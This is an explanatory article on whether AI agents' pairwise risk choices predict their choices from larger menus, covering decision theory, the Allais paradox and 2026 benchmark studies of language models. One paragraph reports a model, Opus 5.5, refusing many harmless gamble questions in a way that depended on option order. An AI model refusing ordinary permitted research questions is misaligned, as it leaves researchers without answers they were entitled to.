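# Whether pairwise preference tests predict AI agents' choices over larger option sets

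## Lotteries, menus and two kinds of independence

In a pairwise preference test, a researcher offers an agent two options and records which one it picks. Economists have long used such tests to measure people's attitudes to risk, and researchers now use them on AI agents, meaning language models that make decisions and act on them. A typical question offers a choice between a fixed sum of money and a gamble. After enough of these questions, the researcher can estimate how much risk the agent will accept and try to predict what it will do in other situations.

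*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) lists some of the jobs that people now hand to language models, such as negotiating on someone's behalf, gathering the information that decides a loan, and advising households on saving. Nobody who delegates such a job can state a preference in advance for every choice that will come up, so the model falls back on its own default attitude to risk. Suppose a developer tests an agent on pairs of options, finds it suitably cautious, and then lets it choose among ten investments, software tools or project plans. The question is whether the pairwise test predicts what the agent will choose from the ten.

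For pairwise results to predict a choice among ten options, the agent's answers on pairs have to fit together into one ranking, and that ranking has to stay the same when the agent sees ten options instead of two. If the developer never tested these ten, a formula has to extend the results from the tested options to these. The agent also has to treat real work the way it treats quiz questions. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a pairwise test from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, warns that nothing guarantees this. The condition that keeps a ranking stable as options are added and the condition behind the usual formula are different, but both are called independence.

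### Lotteries and attitudes to risk

A lottery is an option that yields stated outcomes with stated probabilities. A sure amount is also a lottery, with a single outcome of probability 1. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so an even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. A risk-neutral agent finds that lottery as good as a sure $50. A risk-averse agent prefers the $50, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the lottery.

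Expected utility theory describes such attitudes with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of these numbers, and according to the theory an agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers come from pairwise comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The traveller compares Bangkok for certain with a lottery between the other two cities, and the odds are adjusted until the two options seem equally good. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary (with 1 and 5, Bangkok would get 4), but once they are fixed, the comparisons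 determine the other utilities.

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, work one out for the agent they would like to train, whose utility for x dollars is

u(x) = −exp(−0.01x).

An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected utility of −0.684, the average of u(100) = −0.368 and u(0) = −1. The certainty equivalent is the sure amount c for which −exp(−0.01c) = −0.684, so c = −100 × ln(0.684), or about $38. This agent takes the lottery over a sure $37 and turns it down for a sure $39. It would give up about $12 of the lottery's $50 expected value to avoid the risk.

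The 0.01 in the formula is the agent's risk parameter, and a larger value would make the agent more cautious. The function has what economists call constant absolute risk aversion, which means that an extra $1,000 in the bank multiplies every utility by the same factor and so changes no comparison. By the same arithmetic, a 75% chance of $600, and otherwise nothing, is worth about $138 to this agent, far more than a sure $5. Raising the prize to a million dollars adds less than one dollar to that figure, because u(x) never rises above zero.

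Mikaelson and colleagues separate two attitudes that a single risk parameter combines. Someone who takes a small sure sum over a small chance of a fortune may dislike risk or may have little use for a fortune. Choices between lotteries over money do not by themselves distinguish these explanations.

### Menus, choices and chance

A menu is the set of options an agent can choose from in one decision, and a pair is a menu of two. A choice function states which option the agent picks from every menu. Ten options form 1,013 menus of at least two options, and only 45 of those are pairs. A developer who has tested every pair has observed 45 values of the choice function and can only guess the other 968 by assuming something about how choices from different menus are related.

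Transitivity is the weakest of these assumptions. It means that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Without transitivity, the agent's pairwise preferences may form a cycle, which leaves no ranking to extrapolate from. A standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will swap C for B, then B for A, and then pay a little to swap A for C. It ends up with the option it started with and less money.

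A choice function assumes that an agent always gives the same answer to the same menu. Language models often do not, so Mikaelson and colleagues asked the model each question 50 times to measure how stable its answers were. From the repeated answers they can estimate a choice probability, which is how often the agent picks an option from the same menu. A model that takes the sure amount in 35 of 50 runs has an estimated choice probability of 0.7 for that option.

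The variation comes from the way these models produce text. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ),

where sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called temperature. The program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities. When the model has to answer with the single letter A or B, the sum cancels from the ratio of the two probabilities. The logarithm of that ratio, the log-odds, is just the difference in scores divided by the temperature:

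ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (s_A − s_B)/τ.

Suppose a model answers only A or B, and A's score is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the model answers A in 73% of runs. It answers A in 88% of runs at a temperature of 0.5 and in 62% at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share of A answers approaches 100%. For a one-letter answer, temperature therefore changes how often the model picks the higher-scoring option, but not which option scores higher. If a model writes out its reasoning first, it samples every token of that reasoning in the same way, so two runs can diverge early and end at different options.

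### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) concerns how the other options on a menu affect an agent's choice. If the agent always makes the same choice from a given menu, IIA requires that it still pick that option after other options are removed. If its choices vary, IIA requires that the odds of it picking one option rather than another be the same on every menu that includes both.

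Suppose an agent picks A over B 60% of the time, a ratio of 3 to 2. Suppose we then add a third option, C, and the agent picks it half the time. IIA allows this as long as the agent still picks A and B in a ratio of 3 to 2, which means 30% and 20% of the time. If the agent instead picked A 20% of the time and B 30%, adding C would have reversed its preference between A and B. This is a menu effect, a change in the preference between two options caused by the other options on offer. Menu effects are most puzzling when C is a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another option on every attribute that matters, because the agent has no reason to want it.

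Within a single prompt, the softmax formula makes the odds between A and B depend only on their own scores. This does not guarantee IIA across menus, because the model computes those scores from the whole prompt, which contains the menu. Adding a line that describes option C may change the scores of both A and B, perhaps by different amounts. Buchanan and Foster therefore test IIA by comparing the log-odds in a prompt with two options against the log-odds after a dominated third option is added. Where IIA holds, Luce's rule, a simple formula, can be used to forecast choices from menus of any size from results on pairs.

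### The independence axiom and the Allais paradox

The independence axiom is about preferences between lotteries, not the length of the menu. Take two lotteries, A and B, and mix each with a third lottery, C, so that one mixture gives A with probability p and C otherwise, and the other gives B with probability p and C otherwise. Under the axiom, an agent that likes B at least as much as A also likes the mixture with B at least as much as the mixture with A, whatever C is.

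Researchers need this axiom to justify speaking of an agent's utility function. A theorem that goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility exactly when its preferences are complete (it can compare any two), transitive, continuous in a technical sense, and consistent with the independence axiom. Their book relied on the axiom without stating it. *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains that this happened because von Neumann and Morgenstern mixed classes of equally good lotteries instead of single ones. The axiom first appeared in print in 1950, in papers by Jacob Marschak and John Nash in the same issue of *Econometrica*.

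Two years later the French economist Maurice Allais produced the best-known case against it. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the original amounts in millions of francs. The agent chooses first between P1 and Q1, then between P2 and Q2.

| Lottery | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q1 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
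| Q2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Allais held that a very prudent person would choose P1 and then Q2. No utility function allows both. Under expected utility, a preference for P1 over Q1 means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0). The preference for Q2 over P2 simplifies to the same expression with the sign the other way round.

Mongin rewrites the lotteries as mixtures to show that the fault lies with the independence axiom. Let L pay 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. Then Q1 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of 100 million, and Q2 is an 11% chance of L and an 89% chance of nothing. P1 and P2 are the same mixtures with a certain 100 million in place of L. In both questions, the agent compares 100 million with L, and the questions differ only in the 89% that the two options share.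 If that shared part cancels, the agent has to choose the same way in both.

Many people see nothing obviously foolish in the prudent choices. In the first question, Q1 risks leaving the agent with nothing when it could have had a fortune for certain, while in the second the agent will probably get nothing whichever option it picks. Mongin stresses that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person may choose. Decision theorists did not come to treat it mainly as evidence about how people do choose until the late 1970s. So an agent that breaks the axiom is not obviously defective, though a utility function fitted to its choices will mislead. Researchers have since put questions of Allais's type to AI models.

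### How an agent can meet one condition and break the other

An agent could score each lottery by its expected value in millions of francs, plus a bonus of 50 if the outcome is certain. P1 would score 150, Q1 139, Q2 50 and P2 11. The agent would prefer P1 to Q1 and Q2 to P2, violating the independence axiom as Allais's prudent person does. But its choices from any menu of these lotteries would satisfy IIA, because it would always take the lottery with the highest score, and a lottery's score doesn't depend on the other options.

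An agent could maximise expected value when it faces a pair of options and switch to the cautious utility function −exp(−0.01x) when it faces three or more. Its pairwise choices would all fit expected-utility theory, and it would answer Allais's two questions consistently, with Q1 and Q2. Given a choice between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100, it would take the gamble, because the gamble's expected value of $50 is more than $40. If a sure $5 were added to the menu, the agent would never pick it, because it is worse than the $40. But with three options the agent would use the cautious function, under which the gamble is worth only $38, so it would take the $40. A developer who had tested this agent only on pairs, however many, would have called it risk-neutral and predicted that it would take the gamble.

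A developer who has tested all 45 pairs of ten options and found no cycle needs only IIA, not the independence axiom, to predict the agent's choice from the full menu. If the ten are lotteries the agent has never seen, the developer has to compute their values from a fitted utility function, and the forecast then depends on both conditions (or on IIA and some formula other than expected utility). Pairwise tests can detect violations of the independence axiom, since each of Allais's questions is itself a choice between two lotteries. But if the agent always gives the same answer to the same question, the only violation of IIA that pairwise tests can reveal is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then any option the agent picks from all three is one it would reject in one of the pairs. All other violations of IIA show up only on menus of three or more options.

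## How an AI agent's risk attitude is estimated from pairs

The two main studies of 2026 reached different conclusions about how cautious language models are. Mikaelson and colleagues found most of the newest models close to risk-neutral, whereas all twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested were risk-averse. Both studies used choices between two options but estimated risk attitude from them differently. Mikaelson and colleagues looked for the sure amount at which a model stops gambling, while Buchanan and Foster fitted a risk parameter to choices between many pairs of investments. Other researchers give every option a score, much as chess ratings score players, and compare the scores of gambles with those of sure outcomes.

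### Price lists

A price list is a series of choices between a safer and a riskier option, in which one feature changes from row to row. The economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury published the best-known version in 2002. Their prizes stay the same down the list while the chance of the larger prize grows, so the riskier option becomes steadily more attractive. A risk-neutral person switches to the riskier option as soon as it has the higher expected value. A risk-averse person switches later, and the row where they switch shows how averse they are.

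A simpler list keeps one gamble fixed and varies a sure amount. If an agent prefers the gamble to 8 points but prefers 9 points to the gamble, its certainty equivalent lies between 8 and 9. Each row is a menu of two options, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes when describing fifteen economic choice tasks adapted for language models.

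The gamble in the Rethink Priorities benchmark is an even chance of 20 tokens (game points, not pieces of text) or nothing, with an expected value of 10. The sure amount ranges from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and Mikaelson and colleagues put each of the eleven questions to the model 50 times. In the benchmark's standard procedure, the model sees one question at a time with no hint that there are others, so it cannot use the rest of the list as a reference point. Some experimenters show people the whole list at once.

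The next step is to fit a curve to the answers. If x is the sure amount, the curve is

P(sure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x))),

and the certainty equivalent is the amount at which it crosses 50%, which is −b₀/b₁. Suppose a model takes the sure amount in 10 of 50 runs when it is 8 tokens and in 40 of 50 runs when it is 9. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at 8.5 tokens.

Most of the newest models switch abruptly, always gambling when the sure amount is at or below some threshold and never when it is above. A model that always gambles against a sure 9 tokens and never against 10 gets a fitted certainty equivalent of about 9.5, though the true value could be almost anywhere between 9 and 10. This does not make the model risk-averse, because the gamble's expected value is 10 tokens and a risk-neutral agent offered a sure 10 has no reason to favour either option. If it takes the sure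 amount, its fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore count a result of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality.

A certainty equivalent describes one gamble, so estimating the agent's certainty equivalents for other gambles requires a utility function. Suppose an agent's certainty equivalent for the 20-token gamble is 7.57 tokens. The functions −exp(−0.0506x) and x^0.71 both fit that result, so we can't tell from one price list which is right. If the prize is raised to 200 tokens, however, the gamble is worth about 14 tokens under the exponential function and about 76 under the power function.

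Mikaelson and colleagues did not fit a utility function, because earlier research had not found a single stable one for language models. To compare gambles in different units, they rescale each certainty equivalent so that the gamble's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. Risk neutrality is then 0.5, and a certainty equivalent of 7.57 on a gamble between 0 and 20 becomes 0.38. This scale works only for gambles with even odds, the only kind they tested, so their results don't show how a model would treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

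### What the Rethink Priorities benchmark found

To see how risk attitudes have changed over time, Mikaelson and colleagues ran the 20-token gamble on OpenAI models from five generations, in up to three sizes. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1 would in effect give up almost a quarter of the gamble's expected value to avoid the risk, and GPT-5.6 would give up about 5%. The smaller models changed less steadily. The certainty equivalent of the "mini" model rose from 7.23 in the GPT-4 generation to 10.02 in the next, while that of the smallest, "nano", fell from 8.97 to 7.06 by GPT-5.4. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within about half a token of risk neutrality.

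Newer models also gave steadier answers. The researchers measured how much the certainty equivalent varied over repeated runs of one prompt, and how much it shifted when they changed details that should not matter, such as the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the eleven questions appeared together or separately. For four current models, they also tried 37 rewordings, including one written as a noir detective story, and about 30 versions with an added sentence, such as a mention that it was Tuesday.

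| Model | Spread over repeated runs | Shift from option order | Shift from showing questions together | Shift from answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All of these figures are in tokens, and a higher figure means a less stable model. By this measure, Opus 5 was less stable than the others, although one sentence in the paper calls it "substantially more stable". Swapping the two options moved its certainty equivalent by almost one token, and showing the eleven questions together moved it by about 1.5 tokens.

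Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are both stable and risk neutral because they work out the expected value and choose the larger number. A calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. In support of this, the earlier GPT models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the sure amounts together or wrote out their reasoning, which both make the calculation easier. If this explanation is right, the steady answers come from a procedure the model applies to questions of this type, and it may use another elsewhere. In an appendix, the researchers conclude that a price list and a certainty equivalent do not make a reliable profile of a model's risk attitude, and they then pool 21 conditions.

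Nine models from several companies also faced the 20-token gamble, with each told to choose for itself. Seven had certainty equivalents between 9.50 and 9.64. Llama 4 Maverick was slightly bolder, at 10.44, and Opus 5 slightly more cautious, at 9.10. That last gap is small, but Opus 5 stands out because it becomes more cautious in some of the more detailed scenarios, while most other recent models treat those scenarios much like plain gambles.

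Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. It refused every question in some conditions where the decision concerned the model itself, and up to a third of the questions in some sets of gambles with no story attached. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions. Mikaelson and colleagues left Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis, but they describe its refusals as a more extreme form of risk aversion. That interpretation is doubtful, since an agent that declines to answer has not chosen the sure amount. The refusals also depended on the order of the options. In a scenario about how much autonomy an AI system should have, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. The researchers could not investigate the refusals further because the safety filter returned no reasons.

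### Estimating a risk parameter from log-odds

Buchanan and Foster vary both the return and the risk, whereas a price list varies one amount. In a typical question, the model chooses an investment portfolio for the year. Option A has an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and option B has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. The standard deviation measures how widely the return is likely to vary around its average, so B is riskier as well as having the higher expected return.

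They assume that a return of x per cent has a utility of x − βx², where β is the risk parameter. The average of x is the expected return μ, and the average of x² is σ² + μ², where σ is the standard deviation. An option's expected utility is therefore

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ².

A positive β means that the agent is risk-averse, and a β of zero means that it looks only at the expected return. For option A, R is 100 + 25 = 125. For option B, it is 400 + 144 = 544. The agent prefers B if

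12 − 544β > 5 − 125β,

which means that β is below 7/419, or about 0.017. A single choice of B therefore puts an upper limit on β. Other pairs have other thresholds. If B instead offered 10% with a standard deviation of 30%, only an agent with a β below 5/875, about 0.0057, would choose it.

Log-odds carry more information than bare choices, because they also show how strong each preference is. Buchanan and Foster assume that the log-odds are proportional to the difference in utility:

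ln[P(B)/P(A)] = κ[(μ_B − μ_A) − β(R_B − R_A)].

The scale κ (kappa) determines how strongly a difference in utility affects the odds. A regression on the log-odds from many pairs estimates how much the log-odds change with each extra point of expected return, which is κ, and with each extra unit of R, which is −κβ. Dividing the second number by the first and reversing the sign gives β. If an extra point of return adds 0.5 to the log-odds and an extra 100 units of R subtract 0.2, then κ is 0.5, κβ is 0.002, and β is 0.004.

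Anyone can inspect the internal workings of open-weight models, so the researchers read the log-odds directly from these models' scores for the letters A and B. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish these scores for the models in the study, so the researchers asked those models each question 20 times and estimated the same parameters from the answers. They chose the pairs to be as informative as possible about β, leaving out any in which one option had both the higher return and the lower risk. The open-weight models answered 680 pairs and the others 400, with every pair shown in both orders.

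| Model | Developer | Risk parameter β | Scale κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | Alibaba | 0.003 | 0.311 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | Alibaba | 0.003 | 0.632 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | Google | 0.004 | 1.482 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Anthropic | 0.004 | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 0.004 | 0.488 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Google | 0.004 | 1.044 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Meta | 0.005 | 0.162 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.005 | 0.284 |
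| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.007 | 0.381 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Google | 0.008 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Meta | 0.009 | 0.039 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | Mistral AI | 0.011 | 0.098 |

Every estimate of β is positive, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. All twelve are below 0.017, so according to the formula every model prefers the 12% portfolio to the 5% one. The first eight models in the table would also take the version with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30%, but the last four would not.

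The scale also affects how predictable a model's choice is from one run to the next. For the original pair, the formula predicts that Gemma 4 would choose the 12% portfolio more than 99.9% of the time and the 8B version of Llama 3.1 only about 53% of the time, although both models prefer it.

Buchanan and Foster checked their method on models whose risk parameter, β, was known. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 (8B) to choose as if β were 0.0001 and 0.0045, then estimated β from pairs not used in training. The estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. So the method recovers β when a model's choices follow the formula, but this check cannot show whether an ordinary model's choices follow it.

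For the seven open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in log-odds on the specially chosen pairs, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random from the same range of returns and risks. The estimates of β hardly changed, so the average attitude seems stable over this range even though the formula leaves much of the variation between individual pairs unexplained. The formula also has a built-in limit, because utility peaks and then falls as returns rise. With Ministral's β of 0.0114, the peak is at a return of about 44%, which would imply that the model prefers a return of 44% to one of 60%.

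Wording had a larger effect than the choice of pairs. When the researchers put the same figures in a compact layout, β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 for Ministral and from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to risk neutrality, for Llama 3.1 (8B). Gemma 4's β barely changed. A developer comparing Gemma 4 with Llama would therefore find Llama more cautious under the original wording and much less cautious under the compact one.

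### Correcting for the order of the options

Many language models have a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place or label. Buchanan and Foster measured it by offering two identical portfolios, so that any preference had to come from the labels. Several models put nearly all their probability on one letter.

They correct for the label effect by asking every question twice, with the options swapped. Suppose a model's preference for portfolio X over portfolio Y adds 0.4 to the log-odds of choosing X, and its preference for the label A adds 1 to the log-odds of choosing A. When X is option A, the log-odds of choosing A are 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. When Y is option A, they are −0.4 + 1 = 0.6. Half the difference is 0.4, the preference for X without the label effect. The method works even if the label effect differs from pair to pair, as it did in these experiments, provided that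 it is the same in both orders of any one pair.

The model in this example is more likely to answer A in both orders, even though it prefers X. The seven open-weight models often picked the same position in both orders when the choice was close. They did so in 14% of pairs that traded return against risk, and in 42% of pairs designed to be nearly equal in value. They never did so in the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk.

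Mikaelson and colleagues also present their options in both orders and fit a single curve to the combined answers. If a model switches at 8 tokens in one order and at 10 in the other, the combined answers are evenly split for amounts between those two, so the switch looks gradual even though it is sharp in each order. The researchers therefore take order into account when they judge how gradually a model switches.

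Both corrections estimate what a model would choose if position had no effect. An agent at work sees its options in a particular order, so forecasting its choices requires adding the position bias back in.

### Scores fitted to many pairs

A risk parameter is useful only if the researcher has a formula that turns an option's features into a utility. No such formula exists for outcomes like the gift of a parrot or a change in the law. Researchers can instead give each option its own score and choose the scores that best reproduce the model's pairwise choices.

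In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds between two options equal the difference between their scores:

ln[P(A over B)/P(B over A)] = s_A − s_B.

Luce's rule can be applied to pairs by giving each option the value exp(s), where s is its score. If an agent picks A over B 73% of the time, A's score is 1 higher than B's. If it also picks B over C 73% of the time, A's score is 2 higher than C's, and the scores predict that the agent will pick A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has tested that pair.

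Thurstone's model, which is older, treats the value of an option as a random draw from a bell curve. The agent picks whichever option has the higher draw, so

P(A over B) = Φ[(m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B)],

where m is the average value of an option, v is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If all the variances are equal, the prediction for A over C in the example is 89%, almost the same as before. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's allows the value of some options to vary more than that of others.

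In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models' preferences among 500 written outcomes. They asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, told it to answer only A or B, and repeated the question with the order reversed. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they used a procedure that repeatedly selects the pairs likely to be most informative. Asking about every pair is feasible only for shorter lists. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covered all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times each, which took 102,960 requests.

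To apply the method to risk, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. They estimated a score for each lottery and compared it with the probability-weighted average score of its outcomes. Suppose $0 scores 0, $50 scores 0.8 and $100 scores 1. If the lottery scored 0.5, matching the weighted average, the model would still prefer a sure $50, but only because the second $50 adds less to the score than the first. A lottery score of 0.3 would suggest a dislike of risk itself. In principle, scores can therefore separate a dislike of risk from the diminishing value of extra money, while a certainty equivalent combines the two.

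However, this separation depends on a strong assumption. The scores are based on how consistently a model picks one outcome over another, which may not match how much it values those outcomes when it gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the gap between a lottery's score and the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores was smaller in more capable models. This partly supports the assumption, but they measured only the size of the gap, not its direction, so the result does not show whether the models were cautious or bold.

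Researchers usually check fitted scores by using them to predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the scores passed a threshold of 85% accuracy in all 28 combinations of model and subject. This check does not test whether the same scores predict a choice among three or ten options.

### Why the two studies of 2026 disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. Buchanan and Foster tested models that do not reason before they answer, several of them small or more than a year old. For the older models that were also in the Rethink Priorities study, the results are compatible. GPT-4o, for example, has one of the higher values of β in the table above, and Mikaelson and colleagues found it the most cautious of seven older models, with an average position of 0.17 on the scale where 0.5 is neutral. The near-neutral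 results come mainly from newer models that Buchanan and Foster did not test, such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The studies also differed in how the models answered. Buchanan and Foster limited replies to a single token, so the models could not write out a calculation, while Mikaelson and colleagues ran current models with their developers' default reasoning settings. But reasoning does not always lead to risk neutrality. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models write an explanation before answering, β fell in two and rose in the other two. The subject of the questions may matter more. Buchanan and Foster asked only about investment portfolios, and in the Rethink Priorities study, an investment scenario was the one that made otherwise risk-neutral models cautious.

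Finally, the two measures can describe the same behaviour differently. Suppose we apply the formula x − βx² to the 20-token gamble and treat one token as one percentage point of return. An agent with any positive β takes a sure 10 tokens over the gamble. It turns down a sure 9 as long as

9 − 81β < 10 − 200β,

which holds for any β below 1/119, or about 0.0084. Ten of the twelve models in the table are below that figure. On the price list they would switch between 9 and 10 tokens, exactly as a risk-neutral agent does if it takes the sure amount in a tie. The steps of the list are too large to detect their caution. The exchange rate between tokens and percentage points is arbitrary, and a different one would change the count.

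Both studies tested Qwen 3 (8B), and its results fit this account. Its β, the lowest of the twelve, implies a certainty equivalent of about 9.7 tokens, and its measured value on the price list was 9.50. But when Mikaelson and colleagues offered it gambles of the same shape in dollars, it took every sure amount on the list, even the lowest, which neither estimate would have predicted.

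## The case that pairs are enough

The simplest view is that an agent has a single ranking of its options and always chooses the highest-ranked one available. A developer could then learn the ranking from pairwise tests and use it to predict choices from larger sets. This view is correct under a precise condition, and some evidence suggests that language models come close to meeting it.

### One ranking behind every choice

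When an agent always makes the same choice from the same menu, economists call IIA property alpha. The property holds if, whenever the agent picks an option from a menu, it also picks that option from every smaller version of the menu that still contains it. The statistician Herman Chernoff formulated the property in 1954, and the economist Amartya Sen named it.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove that an agent has property alpha exactly when a single ranking explains all its choices. Choosing by a ranking satisfies property alpha because the top-ranked option on a menu stays on top when other options are removed. For the other direction, say that x beats y if the agent picks x from the pair. If the agent picks x from a menu, then by property alpha it also picks x from the pair of x and any other option y on that menu. So the option the agent picks from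 a menu beats every other option on it, and only one option can do that.

The pairwise wins also form a ranking, because property alpha rules out cycles. If three options formed a cycle, whichever one the agent picked from all three would lose to one of the others in a pair, which would violate property alpha.

The pairs therefore give the whole ranking, but a developer who only wants to predict the agent's choice from all ten options does not need all 45. Nine comparisons are enough. The developer tests the first option against the second, then the winner against the third, and so on down the list.

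An agent can have property alpha without weighing every option. Osborne and Rubinstein show that the property holds for an agent that inspects options in a fixed order and takes the first that is good enough, or the last if none is. An agent that reads down a list of investments and takes the first with an expected return above 10% would have the property, as long as the investments always appear in the same order. If the order changes between menus, the ranking changes too.

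### From odds on pairs to shares of a menu

Property alpha does not cover an agent whose answers vary from run to run. For such an agent, the corresponding result is Luce's rule, which gives each option i a positive value v and predicts that

P(i from menu M) = vᵢ / Σⱼ vⱼ,

where the sum runs over the options on the menu. Suppose an agent picks A over B with odds of 3 to 1, and B over C with odds of 2 to 1. If we set C's value at 1, then B's is 2 and A's is 6. From a menu of all three, the agent should pick A in 6/9 of runs, B in 2/9 and C in 1/9.

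Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, work out which menus a researcher has to test in order to predict the others. The tested menus must link all the options together, so nine pairs in a chain are enough for ten options. But a chain cannot show whether the rule is true, because some set of values will fit any odds along it. A test needs a loop. Going round the loop from A to B to C and back, the product of the choice probabilities must be the same in both directions. In the example, Luce's rule predicts odds of 6 to 1 for A over C, and the products agree:

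3/4 × 2/3 × 1/7 = 1/4 × 1/3 × 6/7 = 1/14.

If the agent picked A over C with odds of only 3 to 1, the products would be 1/8 and 1/16, and no set of values would fit.

A fitted utility function can supply the values for options that nobody has tested. In Buchanan and Foster's formula, an option's value is exp(κV), where V = μ − βR. The table applies this formula to three portfolios, using the Qwen 3 (8B) estimates of κ = 0.311 and β = 0.003.

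| Expected return | Standard deviation | R | V | exp(κV) | Forecast share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 125 | 4.625 | 4.2 | 0.11 |
| 12% | 20% | 544 | 10.368 | 25.1 | 0.65 |
| 8% | 15% | 289 | 7.133 | 9.2 | 0.24 |

The model should pick the 12% portfolio in 86% of runs when the only alternative is the 5% portfolio. That share falls to 65% on the menu of three, although the odds between the 12% and 5% portfolios are still about 6 to 1. If we add seven more options, each as good as the 8% portfolio, the share falls to 24%. Gemma 4, whose κ is almost five times as large, should still pick the 12% portfolio from that menu of ten about 90% of the time. Both models rank the three portfolios in the same order, so forecasting choices from a long menu requires a good estimate of κ as well as the right ranking.

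Luce's rule also requires the odds of choosing one option over another. If a model picks A over B in all 50 runs, the results show which option it prefers but not by how much. Many of the newest models answer this consistently, so their pairwise choices reveal little more than a ranking.

### How well language models fit a single ranking

Buchanan and Foster ran three tests of whether models rank portfolios consistently, all on pairs and with position bias removed. In the dominance test, one portfolio in each pair had a higher return and lower risk, and a model passed if it was more likely to pick that one. All twelve models passed every time, for a score of 1.000.

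In the continuity test, the researchers started with a portfolio the model liked less than a reference portfolio and changed it in steps into one it liked more. A model passed if its preference switched along the way. All twelve models again scored 1.000, but the test is easy to pass, because even a model whose log-odds jumped from −3 to 3 between neighbouring steps would do so. The result therefore does not show that preferences change smoothly between tested options.

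Transitivity is the most informative of the three. The researchers took sets of three portfolios in which the model preferred the first to the second and the second to the third, and checked whether it also preferred the first to the third. A model that answered at random would score about 0.5. Four models scored 1.000 (Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the 70B version of Llama 3.1), and seven scored between 0.957 and 0.994. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857, although the paper's text gives the minimum as 0.957. Haiku's cycles may partly be sampling noise, because the researchers estimated its preferences from 25 answers per question, which can easily reverse a near-tie. Sampling noise cannot explain the cycles in the open-weight models, because the researchers read their log-odds directly. With two other wordings, the open-weight models scored between 0.890 and 1.000.

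Results from other subjects are mixed. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, scores fitted to pairs predicted an average of 94.4% of choices on new pairs across seven models and four subjects, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject. One ranking therefore accounts for most answers, but the errors may still follow a pattern.

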